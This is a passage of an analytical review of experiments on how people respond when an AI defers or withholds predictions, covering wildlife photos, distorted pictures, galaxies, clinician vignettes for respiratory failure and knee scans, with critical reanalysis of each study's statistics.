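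The two explanations predict different results in a working system. A reviewer in the proposed workflow would receive only deferred photographs, so every photograph would carry the notice. If the gain came entirely from people neglecting photographs without a notice, the notice would then add nothing. If the notice itself makes people more careful, it might still help, though perhaps less by the thousandth photograph of the month than in a half-hour survey. Telling reviewers once, at the start, that the AI had deferred every photograph might work just as well.

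Under either explanation, the results still count against the assumption that people's behaviour stays unchanged. The same people judged equally uncertain photographs differently depending on the message, so a single accuracy figure from old labels cannot be right for all four conditions. The experiment doesn't show which condition, if any, the old labels would predict correctly.

### How large and how certain the gain is

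With a deferral rate of 1%, a gain of 3.5 percentage points in accuracy on deferred photographs raises the accuracy of the whole system by 0.035 points. On a memory card of 5,000 photographs, people would classify about two more of the 50 deferred photographs correctly. The AI, at 97.8% accuracy, would make about 109 mistakes on the other 4,950, so anyone who wanted a more accurate count of the animals would do better to work on reducing those mistakes.

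The notice looks more valuable when measured as a share of the benefit of deferring. The AI's own answers were right for about 748 of the 1,297 deferred test photographs. If people did as well on these as participants did in the experiment, they would get about 773 right with no message and 825 with the notice. Deferring would then gain 25 correct answers without the notice and 77 with it, so about two thirds of the benefit would come from the notice. This estimate relies on the approximate split in the table, and experienced volunteers might do better than people with a few minutes' training. But it shows that deferral could easily waste people's time when they are hardly better than the AI on the cases it defers.

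The statistical evidence is also weaker than the small p-values suggest. The researchers' main test compares the gap between messages with the variation among participants. It doesn't account for luck in which photographs were paired with which message, and some photographs were much harder than others. Suppose accuracy on individual photographs varied with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, and the four shuffles were independent. Two messages with no effect would then typically differ by about 4 points, which is as large as the effect of the notice, simply because one was paired with easier photographs.

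The calculation rests on a guess about the spread. The risk disappears if each photograph appeared equally often with every message, but the researchers say only that the shuffles were random and separately seeded, which does not guarantee equal frequency. Accuracy was also higher with the notice when a prediction was on the screen, which is somewhat reassuring because that comparison uses two other sets of photographs. An experiment with several hundred photographs, each shown equally often with all four messages, would settle the matter.

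Nobody appears to have directly replicated the experiment. In August 2026 Pesenti and colleagues could point to only "a handful of studies" on how people think and behave when an AI defers to them, and the others they describe address different questions. Bondi and colleagues did not expect their specific results to hold across other datasets, other ways of working with an AI or other levels of expertise.

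### Whether people concentrated harder

The researchers' explanation for the gain is that participants took the notice as a sign that the photograph was difficult, and so concentrated harder. The experiment did not measure effort, and the researchers recommend that future studies record how long people take.

There is slight evidence that a notice makes a case seem harder. In the hospital experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians rated the difficulty of each case from 1 to 4. The average was 1.17 without an AI, 1.20 when they saw all of its predictions and 1.27 when it withheld some. The differences are small, and the researchers did not test them for significance.

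Little is known about whether people then work harder. No published study seems to have timed people on the same cases with and without a deferral notice. *Temporal experience modifies future thoughts* provides the closest psychological evidence, from an experiment that led people to believe some stimuli were harder to judge than others, although all were equally hard. There was some sign in the response times that people spent longer on the stimuli they believed were harder, but the researchers present this only as a possibility that needs further testing.

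The fact-checking experiment has better data on time. In its first stage, 1,501 participants judged 30 statements each, taking 47 seconds per statement on average. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave it a 100% chance of being true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance, so people do seem to adjust their effort to how sure the AI is.

But this could mean that people relax when the AI is confident rather than try harder when it is unsure. In the second stage, Agarwal and colleagues also had people judge statements without seeing any of the AI's estimates. This took them about 48 seconds per statement, compared with 45 when they saw all the estimates, so on balance the estimates saved effort. If the wildlife participants behaved the same way, they may have put less effort into photographs they thought the AI had found easy, in which case the notice itself would have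 had no effect.

Hospital data show a similar pattern and are equally hard to interpret. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied software that tags some mammograms as normal and leaves others unclassified. Radiologists took a median of 16 seconds over a scan with the tag and 30 seconds over an unclassified one. The unclassified scans were probably harder to read anyway, and the researchers could not time radiologists working without the software.

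Information about uncertainty does not always slow people down, either. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 30 pharmacists, half of whom checked filled prescriptions with an AI that displayed how certain it was. They generally decided faster than pharmacists working without an AI, except when the AI wrongly advised them to reject a correct drug. But the AI made a recommendation in every case, so the trial did not test the effect of telling people that the AI has deferred.

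Even if people try harder, they may not become much more accurate. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the drop in effort when people saw accurate AI estimates had only a small effect on the quality of their own information, even though they could search the web in that task. With a photograph, people can only look longer, which will reveal an antelope behind a bush but not an animal too far away to make out. The table is consistent with this, since the notice seems to have helped on the photographs people found easier but not on those where they did no better than chance.

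The notice could also have raised accuracy without making participants try harder. Most camera-trap frames are empty. If participants expected the same of these photographs, they would have leaned towards "no animal" when in doubt and missed many of the 40 animals. A notice that made them suspect a hidden animal would have corrected that bias and improved their scores, because half of the photographs contained one. Counting missed animals and false alarms separately would help distinguish this explanation from better concentration, but Bondi and colleagues report the notice's effect only on overall accuracy. When Jabbour and colleagues later counted the two kinds of error separately among hospital clinicians, false negatives had risen while false positives had hardly changed.

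## Two experiments on which cases people receive and whether they know why

In the wildlife experiment, everyone judged photographs that the AI had deferred, and only the message varied. In practice, deferral also changes which cases people see. Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, separated the two effects. Receiving selected cases raised people's accuracy by about 17 percentage points, while knowing about the AI made no detectable difference. Pesenti and colleagues later told everyone about the deferral and varied the mix of cases instead. People did worse when most of the cases had the same correct answer.

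### Pictures chosen to suit people

Hemmer and colleagues used 1,200 pictures, each showing one of 16 things such as an airplane, a bear or a boat, and distorted enough to be hard for both people and AI. In their system, a classifier predicted what each picture showed, and another model, trained on the answers of online workers, estimated how likely a person was to recognise it. The system deferred a picture when that estimate was higher than the classifier's confidence in its own answer. This is a form of learning to defer, so the deferred pictures tended to be ones that suited people.

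The 196 participants, recruited through Prolific, were split into three groups. Each person labelled 20 pictures after three practice ones. The informed group labelled pictures the AI had deferred. They read at the start that the AI would decide whether to label each picture or pass it on, and they saw a notice with each one they received. They also saw five extra pictures that the AI had already labelled. The uninformed group labelled pictures from the same deferred set, but their instructions did not mention the AI's role. The control group had the same instructions as the uninformed group but labelled pictures drawn at random from the whole test set.

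Afterwards, everyone rated their satisfaction with the task and their self-efficacy, which is a person's belief in their own ability to do it.

| Group | Accuracy | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | Self-efficacy (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed, deferred pictures | 84.5% | 3.65 | 5.29 |
| Uninformed, deferred pictures | 83.7% | 3.62 | 5.37 |
| Control, random pictures | 67.1% | 3.35 | 4.63 |

The uninformed and control groups differed only in which pictures they received, so selection alone raised accuracy by 16.6 points. The accuracy gap between the informed and uninformed groups, which differed only in what they knew, was 0.8 points (p = 0.93).

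The AI alone was right on 75.8% of the test pictures but on only 60% of the deferred ones. When the informed group's answers replaced the AI's on the deferred pictures, combined accuracy rose to 80.0%. These figures imply that the system deferred roughly 40 pictures, or about 17% of the test set. Someone who estimated people's accuracy from the control group's 67.1% would have predicted a combined accuracy of about 77% and missed most of the gain. Old answers can be a poor guide to accuracy on deferred cases because they come from a different mix of cases, even if the notice doesn't change how people answer.

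### What the null result can rule out

Hemmer and colleagues conclude that awareness of the AI's role neither helped nor hurt, but their data don't rule out an effect in either direction. If the three groups were about equal in size, each had about 65 people, and scores on the deferred pictures had a standard deviation of about 12 points. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of being informed then runs from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 5.

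The 3.5-point gain from the notice in the wildlife experiment is well inside that interval. An experiment with groups of 65 would detect a true effect of that size only about 40% of the time, and would need about 180 people per group to detect it 80% of the time. The researchers calculated their sample size in advance, but for a test of whether all the variables in their regression together explained any of the variation in scores, which was easy to show because selection had a large effect.

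The informed group beat the control group by 17.4 points, and the notice can plausibly account for at most about 5 of them. A company that installed such a system with notices and compared its reviewers' performance before and after could easily credit the notices with a gain that came mostly from the choice of cases.

The two experiments may be consistent with each other. If the gain in the wildlife experiment came from people neglecting photographs that had no notice, this experiment should have found no effect of awareness, because its uninformed group could not misread the absence of a notice. It did find no effect, but the interval is so wide that this is only weak support for the explanation.

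A notice could also help less here. Learning that the AI had deferred a picture gave no reason to prefer any of the 16 possible answers, whereas the wildlife notice could have prompted people to answer "animal" more often. Anyone who took the notice to mean that a picture was difficult would have been wrong, because people found the deferred pictures easier than the rest.

The content of the message may matter more than its presence. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Task Delegation from AI to Humans*, gave one group of participants information about the AI's function, another group information about its advantages, and a third group neither. Information about the AI's function made people more accurate, and information about its advantages led them to complete more images. The notice in the picture experiment gave no reason for the deferral, and Hemmer and colleagues recommend testing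 notices that do.

### Whether self-efficacy explains the gain

Hemmer and colleagues took their explanation from research on managers, in which employees who receive delegated work feel more empowered and often perform better. They propose that deferral raises people's self-efficacy, which raises their accuracy and satisfaction.

The uninformed group's self-efficacy was as high as the informed group's, although they did not know that anyone or anything had delegated work to them. Feeling trusted by an AI therefore cannot explain their result, which is a problem for the comparison with managers.

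The timing is also a problem, because participants rated their self-efficacy after labelling the pictures, and those who had just recognised most of them had good reason to feel capable. The researchers used a mediation analysis, which splits an effect into the part that passes through an intermediate variable and the part that does not, but this cannot show whether confidence produced accuracy or accuracy produced confidence. Even at face value, self-efficacy accounts for only about a seventh of the effect on accuracy. After statistical adjustments, the informed group got 3.44 more pictures right out of 20 than the control group, and 0.47 of those passed through self-efficacy.

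Self-efficacy mediated nearly all of the effect on satisfaction. But one of the three satisfaction questions asked how satisfied people were with their own performance, which is close to asking about self-efficacy again.

More likely, people enjoyed pictures they could recognise. If so, a system that defers the cases people find hardest could leave them less satisfied and less confident, whatever it tells them. A plain confidence threshold can easily defer those cases when people and the AI struggle with the same ones, as they did with the wildlife photographs.

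### How deferral rules over-select the rare class

The 1,200 pictures were spread evenly over the 16 classes. In many real tasks with two possible answers, one is far more common, and a deferral rule does not select cases equally from both.

Pesenti and colleagues trained models on chest X-rays, 3.21% of which showed a pneumothorax. They tried three deferral rules, each set to defer about 10% of cases. A plain confidence threshold deferred 48.3% of the X-rays with a pneumothorax. The rule that Hemmer and colleagues used, which compares the AI's confidence with the person's, deferred 46%. A third method, which trains the classifier and the deferral rule together, deferred 38.1%.

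A model trained on few examples of a condition tends to give less certain predictions for new cases of it. Scores for a rare condition also start low, so even fairly strong signs of disease may raise a score only into the uncertain range.

Suppose 1,000 X-rays arrive with the same share of pneumothorax, about 32 cases. The rules would place between 12 and 16 of those cases among the 100 deferred X-rays. A deferred X-ray would then be four or five times as likely as an average one to show pneumothorax, but X-rays with the condition would still be a small minority of those she sees.

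The deferred sets were much more lopsided when the researchers made a class rare only in the training data. When they removed galaxy images of one class from training, that class's share of the deferred set rose from about half to about 90% under two of the rules, and from 45.9% to 67.4% under the rule that compares confidence. With tweets that people had sorted into hate speech, offensive language and neither, about 90% of the deferred tweets came from one class under each of the three rules. A hospital could get similarly lopsided sets if it bought an AI trained on patients who rarely had a condition that its own patients often have.

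### A run of similar galaxies

To test how an unbalanced set of deferred cases affects people, Pesenti and colleagues recruited 300 participants on Prolific and excluded those who left the browser tab more than once, leaving 226. Each participant judged whether 150 galaxies were smooth or non-smooth. Smooth galaxies fade gradually from the centre, while non-smooth ones show structure such as spiral arms. One group received 135 smooth galaxies and 15 non-smooth ones, another received the reverse, and a balanced group received 75 of each. All three groups saw images drawn from the same two pools of deferred cases, so differences in the pictures cannot explain the results.

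All participants read that the model had "decided it was safer/better to involve a human decision maker" for these 150 images. They did not learn how the images were split between the classes or whether their answers were right. They saw six examples of each class, which may have suggested an even mix. The experiment shows what happens when people know that an AI deferred the cases but do not know which class is more common among them. It cannot show the effect of the notice itself, because everyone received it.

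| Deferred set | Accuracy on smooth galaxies | Accuracy on non-smooth galaxies | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% smooth | 62% | 86% | 65% |
| Balanced | 72% | 78% | 75% |
| 90% non-smooth | 79% | 65% | 66% |

(The 78% and 65% for non-smooth galaxies follow from the other figures.)

Compared with the balanced group, people were less accurate on whichever class was common, and the drop was statistically significant for both classes. They were more accurate on non-smooth galaxies when these were rare. Accuracy on smooth galaxies also rose when they were rare, from 72% to 79%, but this gain could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

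Overall accuracy was about 10 points lower in the lopsided groups, but people were hardly worse at telling the two kinds of galaxy apart. With both classes weighted equally, the three groups scored 74%, 75% and 72%, and the researchers' main test found no significant difference between these scores. The groups differed in where they drew the line between the classes. The group with 90% smooth galaxies called only 57% of its galaxies smooth, but would have called 67% smooth by the balanced group's standards. This shift made the group more accurate on the 15 rare galaxies and less accurate on the other 135.

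### Why people turned against the common answer

Pesenti and colleagues suggest that this is the test-taker's effect. A student who has just answered "C" five times in a row may change a correct answer because she expects the correct answers to be spread evenly. Likewise, participants who expected a fairly even mix of smooth and non-smooth galaxies might have called a doubtful galaxy non-smooth after a long run of smooth ones. This would explain why they made most of their extra mistakes on the common class.

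The better-known prevalence effect predicts the opposite. People miss a larger share of targets, such as weapons in luggage or cancers in mammograms, when those targets are rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people demand more evidence before reporting a target when targets are rare, with no reliable change in their ability to recognise one. The galaxy participants did better on the 15 rare galaxies, but would have done worse if they had behaved this way.

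For more direct evidence, the galaxy researchers looked at when participants switched from one answer to the other. In both lopsided groups, but not in the balanced group, the new answer was more likely to be wrong after a longer run of identical answers. They present this analysis as exploratory rather than conclusive.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people who judged each galaxy with no memory of earlier ones would produce the same pattern. At the accuracies in the table, a participant who saw 135 smooth galaxies would answer "non-smooth" about 64 times and be right about 13 times, or 20%. Her "smooth" answers would be right 98% of the time. Most of her long runs would be of "smooth" answers, so the switch that ended a long run would usually be to "non-smooth", and usually wrong. Her accuracy when switching would fall from about 64% after a single answer to about 43% after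 five identical ones, even if she never began to doubt herself. A fairer analysis would test whether people misjudge galaxies of one type, such as smooth ones, more often after a long run of "smooth" answers than after a short one.

The accuracy figures in the table do not have this flaw, but they fit another explanation that the galaxy paper does not discuss. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), people judged whether each dot in a series was blue. When blue dots became rare, they began to call purple dots blue. Participants who saw few non-smooth galaxies may likewise have begun to see structure in galaxies they would otherwise have called smooth.

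Feedback seems to determine which way people err. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10% and either told participants after each answer whether it was right or gave them no feedback. With feedback, people called fewer of the ambiguous dots blue, as the prevalence effect predicts, but without it they called more of them blue. The galaxy participants had no feedback, and they responded as this result predicts.

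The stretched category and the test-taker's effect are closely related. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice how seldom they answer "blue" and compensate, much as a student breaks up a run of "C"s. The experiment did not test whether people come to see the galaxies differently, as in a stretched category, or only hesitate to repeat an answer, as in the test-taker's effect.

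Studies of medical images found a similar but weaker dependence on feedback. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, people became more reluctant to report rare lesions when they received feedback. Without feedback, they shifted slightly the other way, but the shift was not statistically significant. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* tested experts and novices on images of cancerous and normal blood cells. According to Caruso and colleagues, both groups became more reluctant to report rare cancerous cells when they had feedback, and neither shifted significantly without it. Trained reviewers of deferred cases may therefore be less prone than the galaxy participants to over-report a rare class, but quick feedback could make them miss it.

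### A warning that nobody has tested

Pesenti and colleagues propose, but did not test, telling people that deferred cases may be unevenly distributed between classes. This should help if participants went wrong because they expected an even mix, but it may do little if the rarity of one class changed how the galaxies looked to them. Levari and colleagues told some participants that blue dots would "definitely decrease", and the effect remained. It also remained when they instructed people to be consistent and paid them for it. However, their warning did not say how large the decrease would be, and a notice that nine in ten galaxies are smooth might work better.

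The warning might also raise accuracy by leading people to ignore the rare class. A participant who knew the split could score 90% by answering "smooth" every time, compared with the 65% that people managed, but would miss every non-smooth galaxy. If the rare class were a dangerous disease, such a warning would do great harm.

The right warning also depends on what people already expect. The galaxy participants had no experience of the usual mix, whereas a radiologist who normally sees a pneumothorax in 3% of X-rays would find one in 12% to 16% of the deferred ones. When Levari and colleagues made blue dots more common, people became stricter about what they called blue, and a radiologist who reacted the same way would miss more cases. The hospital should tell her in the notice that the condition is several times more frequent among deferred X-rays than among the ones she is used to. It could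 estimate this ratio from past X-rays with known diagnoses, and would have to update it whenever its patients or the AI changed.

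## Hospital clinicians told that the model defers to them

Jabbour and colleagues tested a deferral notice on clinicians who regularly treat respiratory failure. When clinicians read that the model deferred to them on a condition, they failed to treat 42% of the patients who had it, compared with 31% without any AI. This is the main evidence that a notice can do harm, but the study can't show whether a blank screen would have been better or worse.

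### Nine patients and three possible diagnoses

The 259 clinicians worked in nine US states. About seven in ten were attending physicians (fully trained doctors), and most of the others were physician assistants or nurse practitioners, whose training is shorter. Each clinician worked through nine vignettes, written cases with a medical history, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The vignettes described real patients who came to one academic hospital in 2017 with acute respiratory failure.

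Three conditions commonly cause acute respiratory failure: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term narrowing of the airways. A patient can have any combination of them, or none. Clinicians rated the likelihood of each condition from 0 to 100 and then chose treatments. The standard treatments are antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD. At least four physicians had already reviewed each patient's record to determine which conditions were present, and a treatment decision counted as correct if it matched their diagnosis.

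All the clinicians judged the first three patients without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all of the AI's scores and 134 to see them with selective prediction, which replaced some scores with the words "the model defers to you" and left the patient's other scores visible.

Before seeing these cases, clinicians in the selective group had to pass a knowledge check on what a deferral meant. The check offered three answers: the tool's estimate was "absent", it was "present", or it could be either and clinicians should make their own assessment. They had to confirm the third answer before continuing, so the researchers had explicitly warned them not to read a deferral as a "no".

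The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, rather than building a system to detect unreliable ones. The AI had made 135 predictions about 45 patients, and 75% of the predictions were correct. The researchers withheld 28 of them, spread over 23 patients, from the selective group. About 89% of these were wrong. The other group saw all 135 predictions. The 107 that both groups saw were 91% accurate. A poor withholding rule therefore can't explain the results.

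### More missed treatments but no fewer unnecessary ones

The main results cover only the 28 selected predictions.

| | No AI | Mostly wrong advice shown | Advice withheld, with notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Condition present but untreated | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Condition absent but treated | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Diagnostic accuracy | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Condition present but not diagnosed | 39% | 44% | 46% |
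| Condition absent but diagnosed | 28% | 44% | 21% |

Wrong advice led clinicians to give more unnecessary treatments and miss more necessary ones. Withholding that advice eliminated almost all of the increase in unnecessary treatments but none of the increase in missed ones.

For a patient who had the condition, a wrong prediction was a low score, indicating that the condition was unlikely. Clinicians who saw these mostly wrong scores left 41% of such patients untreated, about the same as the 42% among clinicians who read the neutral notice.

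The overall accuracy figures do not show this. Treatment accuracy with the notice was 55%, which was not significantly below the 62% that clinicians managed alone, but that result does not rule out a real loss. Wrong advice had lowered accuracy by 12 points, and withholding it recovered only 5 of them. The researchers compared each group with clinicians working alone and did not compare the notice group with the group given wrong advice, so the 5-point recovery was not tested for significance.

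Diagnosis and treatment also changed in different ways. With the notice, clinicians missed more diagnoses but made fewer false ones. If present and absent conditions are weighted equally, their diagnostic accuracy was 66.5% both alone and with the notice, so they became more reluctant to diagnose but no worse at telling present conditions from absent ones. By the same measure, treatment accuracy fell from 64.5% to 58.5%, because clinicians missed more treatments without choosing fewer unnecessary ones. This difference is hard to explain, since they chose treatments immediately after giving their diagnoses.

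Chance may partly explain these results. The rise in missed treatments was statistically significant, but the rise in missed diagnoses, from 39% to 46%, was not, and the researchers had chosen their sample size to detect changes in diagnostic accuracy. The study also collected many judgements on only 28 conditions. Always giving the more common answer would have been right 53.5% of the time, which implies that either 13 or 15 of the conditions were present. Every figure for missed conditions in the table is therefore based on at most 15 present conditions, and a different set of patients could give a different result.

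Later work sometimes states the finding too strongly. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on medical AI that interprets images, cites the experiment as showing that clinicians told of an abstention "miss more diagnoses and treatments than with no model at all". The evidence supports the claim for treatments but is only suggestive for diagnoses.

### Differences by training and experience with AI

Physicians responded to the notice in much the same way as physician assistants and nurse practitioners, who have less extensive training. Missed treatments rose from 32% to 43% among physicians and from 31% to 41% in the other group. Wrong advice affected the physician assistants and nurse practitioners more, raising their rate of unnecessary treatment from 36% to 60%, compared with a rise from 40% to 52% among physicians.

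The notice seemed to have little effect on clinicians who had used AI at work. Their missed treatments rose from 35% to 37%, while those of other clinicians rose from 30% to 43%. The difference was much smaller for missed diagnoses, which rose by 5 points among clinicians with AI experience and 8 points among the rest. This is weak evidence that experience protects people, because only 37 of the clinicians who saw the notice had used AI, and clinicians with AI experience were also older and more often physicians. The researchers did not test any of these subgroup differences for significance because the groups were too small.

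### Why a deferral might make clinicians treat less

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the deferral to mean that the patient did not have the condition, despite the knowledge check. People can answer a question about the instructions correctly and still be swayed by a missing score twenty minutes later, especially when they can see other scores beside it.

Even someone who treated the deferral as Bayesian evidence, as described earlier, would have been wrong to read it this way. About half of the 28 deferred conditions were present. Across all 135 predictions, the more common answer was right 68% of the time, so presumably only about a third of the conditions were present. A clinician who knew these rates should have become more willing to treat a deferred condition.

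The researchers' other explanation is availability bias, the tendency to judge something as more likely when it comes to mind easily. If the screen shows scores for heart failure and COPD, the clinician may think of those two first and give pneumonia less weight. But clinicians had to rate all three conditions for every patient, so they could not simply forget about pneumonia.

Both explanations predict that clinicians will miss more of the deferred conditions, but only availability bias predicts that they will also diagnose too often the conditions whose scores remain visible. The published results show no sign of this. On the 107 predictions that everyone saw, the selective group gave unnecessary treatment in 16% of cases and the group that saw every score did so in 17%. This is a weak test, though, because most of those judgements concerned patients for whom nothing was hidden.

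A better test would withhold all three scores for some patients. If clinicians still missed more conditions, availability could not be the reason, because no displayed condition would draw their attention away from the others. Researchers could also ask clinicians, after each case, to guess what score the AI had given the deferred condition. Clinicians who took the deferral notice as a negative prediction should guess a low score.

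An earlier version of the paper gave a third possible reason, that the notice made clinicians think more slowly and analytically, which some research links to more diagnostic errors. Clinicians rated cases as slightly harder when the AI withheld some scores, but there is little sign that they slowed down. The selective group took a median of 20 minutes to complete the whole survey, and the other group took 19.

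Whatever the cause, the ratings fit poorly with Bondi and colleagues' idea that a notice helps by marking a case as difficult. The clinicians seem to have found deferred cases harder, yet they missed more treatments.

### When some of the advice stays on the screen

Reviewers answer only one question about each wildlife photograph, so they get no advice when the AI withholds its answer. In the hospital experiment, patients with a withheld score had an average of 1.2 scores hidden and 1.8 still showing. This partial withholding gives people more to draw conclusions from.

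The visible scores may give the clinician a reason to stop looking for other diagnoses. If a breathless patient has a high score for heart failure, that diagnosis explains the breathlessness, and the clinician may see less need to consider pneumonia. If every score were hidden, she would have no ready-made explanation. Jabbour and colleagues could check this in their existing data by comparing missed treatments among patients with a high visible score and patients whose visible scores were all low. If clinicians instead read a deferral as a "no", the rate of missed treatments should rise about equally in both groups.

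Experiments with lists of suggested diagnoses offer some indirect evidence. In *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, a list improved accuracy only if it contained the correct diagnosis. Without it, people tended to do worse than those with no list, but the difference was not statistically significant. In *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, physicians changed their first diagnosis more often when the list omitted the most likely diagnosis than when it included it. Neither group differed detectably from physicians without a list.

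These results suggest that people who see part of a set reason differently from people who see all of it, though the size and even the direction of the effect are uncertain. Unlike a list that omits a diagnosis, a deferral notice draws attention to the condition.

Medical models will probably often withhold some predictions while showing others, because one scan or set of records can support predictions about many conditions. If a hospital tested its notice only on a system with a single output, it would learn little about how clinicians interpret the same notice when it appears beside scores for other conditions.

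### What the study's comparisons can show

Clinicians in the selective group saw the notice whenever a score was withheld, so the study is not evidence that hospitals should withhold scores silently. If clinicians took "the model defers to you" as a "no" even after a compulsory explanation, an unexplained blank space could easily mislead them more. To find out, researchers would need another group for whom the same 28 scores were withheld without a notice.

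The order of the cases is a more serious problem for the main result. Clinicians always judged three patients without AI and then six with it, so comparing "no AI" with "notice" also compares early cases with late ones. Missed treatments rose by about 10 points in both AI groups. Fatigue or haste in the later cases could explain at least part of that rise.

As the survey went on, clinicians' treatment accuracy rose on the conditions with mostly accurate predictions, from 76% without AI to 81% in the group that saw every score and 83% in the selective group. This doesn't rule out fatigue, because good advice could have hidden its effects. A third group that judged all nine patients without AI would have shown whether fatigue lowered accuracy.

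The comparison between the two AI groups does not have this flaw, because the researchers assigned clinicians to them at random and both groups saw the AI cases at the same stage. In that comparison, replacing mostly wrong advice with a notice reduced unnecessary treatment by 14 points and made almost no difference to missed treatment. This result favours the notice more than the comparison with no AI does, and it may be more relevant to a hospital that has already installed the AI and is deciding whether to hide its worst predictions.

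Vignettes also leave out much of what happens on a ward. A clinician there can order another test, ask a colleague, or start antibiotics and stop them the next day if the results suggest another diagnosis. In the survey, the clinician made one decision, and antibiotics given as a precaution counted as an error if the reviewers had judged that the patient did not have pneumonia. Jabbour and colleagues note that the pressure of real decisions might change how much clinicians rely on AI, and that formal training might reduce the rise in missed conditions.

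### How accurate a withholding rule has to be

In practice, a rule for withholding predictions must be applied before the correct diagnosis is known, so it will hide some correct predictions and show some wrong ones. The experiment allows a rough estimate of how much these errors matter.

Hiding the mostly wrong predictions raised treatment accuracy by 5 points, from 50% to 55%. Hiding a correct prediction would lower accuracy by about 5 points, from 81% to 76%, if clinicians fell back to their unaided level, and by more if the notice itself did harm. On these figures, withholding improves treatment only if more than half of the hidden predictions are wrong. For diagnosis, the gain is 9 points and the loss is 6, so more than 40% would have to be wrong.

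A well-calibrated model's answer to a yes-or-no question is wrong at most half the time, even when its score is exactly in the middle. A plain confidence threshold would therefore never meet the standard for treatment, and would meet the standard for diagnosis only if it hid just the least certain predictions. This estimate is crude, because a score of 52 probably sways clinicians less than a score of 95 and so does less harm when it is wrong. But it suggests that the experiment tested withholding under unusually favourable conditions. A rule might do better if it could identify the model's confident errors, which a threshold on the model's own confidence cannot do.

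Real models are often badly calibrated, which makes the problem worse. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, trained models to identify 25 conditions in intensive-care patients and then withheld the most uncertain predictions. One leading model's average score for ranking patients with a condition above those without it fell from 0.739 to 0.705 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), when withholding those predictions should have raised it. The models were often unsure when they were right and confident when they were wrong, particularly about rare conditions. That leading model's average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 2 percentage points overall but 49 points for patients who had the condition.

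Language models can also fail to abstain when they should. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) tested one on altered medical questions. Human annotators judged that a clinician would have deferred or asked for more information on 38 of them, and the model abstained on only 5 of those. Clinicians using such a system would rarely see a notice that the model had abstained and would still receive most of the bad advice.

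### Estimates that assume clinicians do not change

In 2023, sports-medicine researchers in Beijing published a simulation of withheld advice based on scans of injured knees. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals judged 200 scans for a torn ligament, once with an AI's advice and once without, two weeks apart. The advice raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. It corrected 833 of their 8,000 judgements and turned 132 correct ones into errors.

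The researchers found that the AI was more likely to mislead clinicians than to correct them when its output was between about 0.10 and 0.88. They proposed hiding the advice in that range, which covered 16 of the 200 scans. To estimate the effect, they took each clinician's answers from the round with AI and, for those 16 scans, swapped in the clinician's answers from the round without it. The number of judgements in which the AI misled clinicians fell by 41.7%, while the number it corrected fell by only 3.2%. Total mistakes fell from 290 to 265.

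No clinician worked with the advice hidden, so the whole estimate depends on the assumption that they would behave as they did without AI. Clinicians made 640 judgements on the 16 scans, so 25 fewer mistakes is about 4 fewer per 100 judgements. If hiding the advice made clinicians about 4 percentage points less accurate on those scans than they were without AI, the benefit would disappear.

In the hospital experiment, clinicians who saw the notice were 1 point less accurate at diagnosis than clinicians working alone, and 7 points less accurate at treatment. If the notice caused a 1-point loss on the knee scans, hiding the advice would still prevent about 19 mistakes compared with showing it. A 7-point loss would instead lead to about 45 more mistakes than showing it. The 1-point loss is the better guide because reading a knee scan is a diagnostic task, but neither figure is precise. The researchers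 also chose the range of outputs to hide using the same answers they then tested it on, so their estimate is probably somewhat optimistic.

Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, ran larger simulations with emergency-department records from two hospitals. They trained a second model to find predictions likely to be wrong or uncertain, and hid those predictions from simulated clinicians. The simulated clinicians accepted every warning about certain high-risk patients and one in five of the other warnings. When the system hid a prediction, they kept the decision the real clinicians had recorded.

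In one of the tasks, predicting which patients would return within 30 days, clinicians' own decisions scored 0.905 on the same scale, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Showing them every prediction lowered the score to 0.814, while the best method of hiding some predictions raised it to 0.914. If clinicians behaved slightly differently, most of the 0.1 improvement over showing every prediction should remain, but the 0.009 gain over clinicians working alone might disappear.

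Brown and colleagues acknowledge that they did not consider how people interpret a missing alert, and propose a clinical trial with three groups: one that sees a recommendation for every patient, one for which the system hides some recommendations, and one without AI. This trial would separate the effect of the AI from the effect of case order, which the vignette experiment did not. It would still need a fourth group, so that some clinicians see a notice where a recommendation is missing and others see nothing.

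## Mammograms on which the AI says nothing

In the hospital experiment, no group had the AI's advice withheld without an explanation. Research on mammography covers this case, because computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious spots on a scan, leaves some scans unmarked. In one comparison, film readers with CAD recalled women for further tests in 33% of their decisions about cancers the software had not marked, compared with 54% for readers without CAD. The two groups of readers differed in ways that could explain much of the gap, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that people take a missing mark as an all-clear.

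### Nine cancers without a mark

The figures come from *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, a 2004 study by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues. They started from a British trial in which 50 readers judged 180 cases, once with a CAD program and once without. The program made no significant difference to how many cancers the readers caught or how many healthy women they recalled. But there were only about 16 cancers that the program failed to mark correctly, too few to show how readers respond when it fails.

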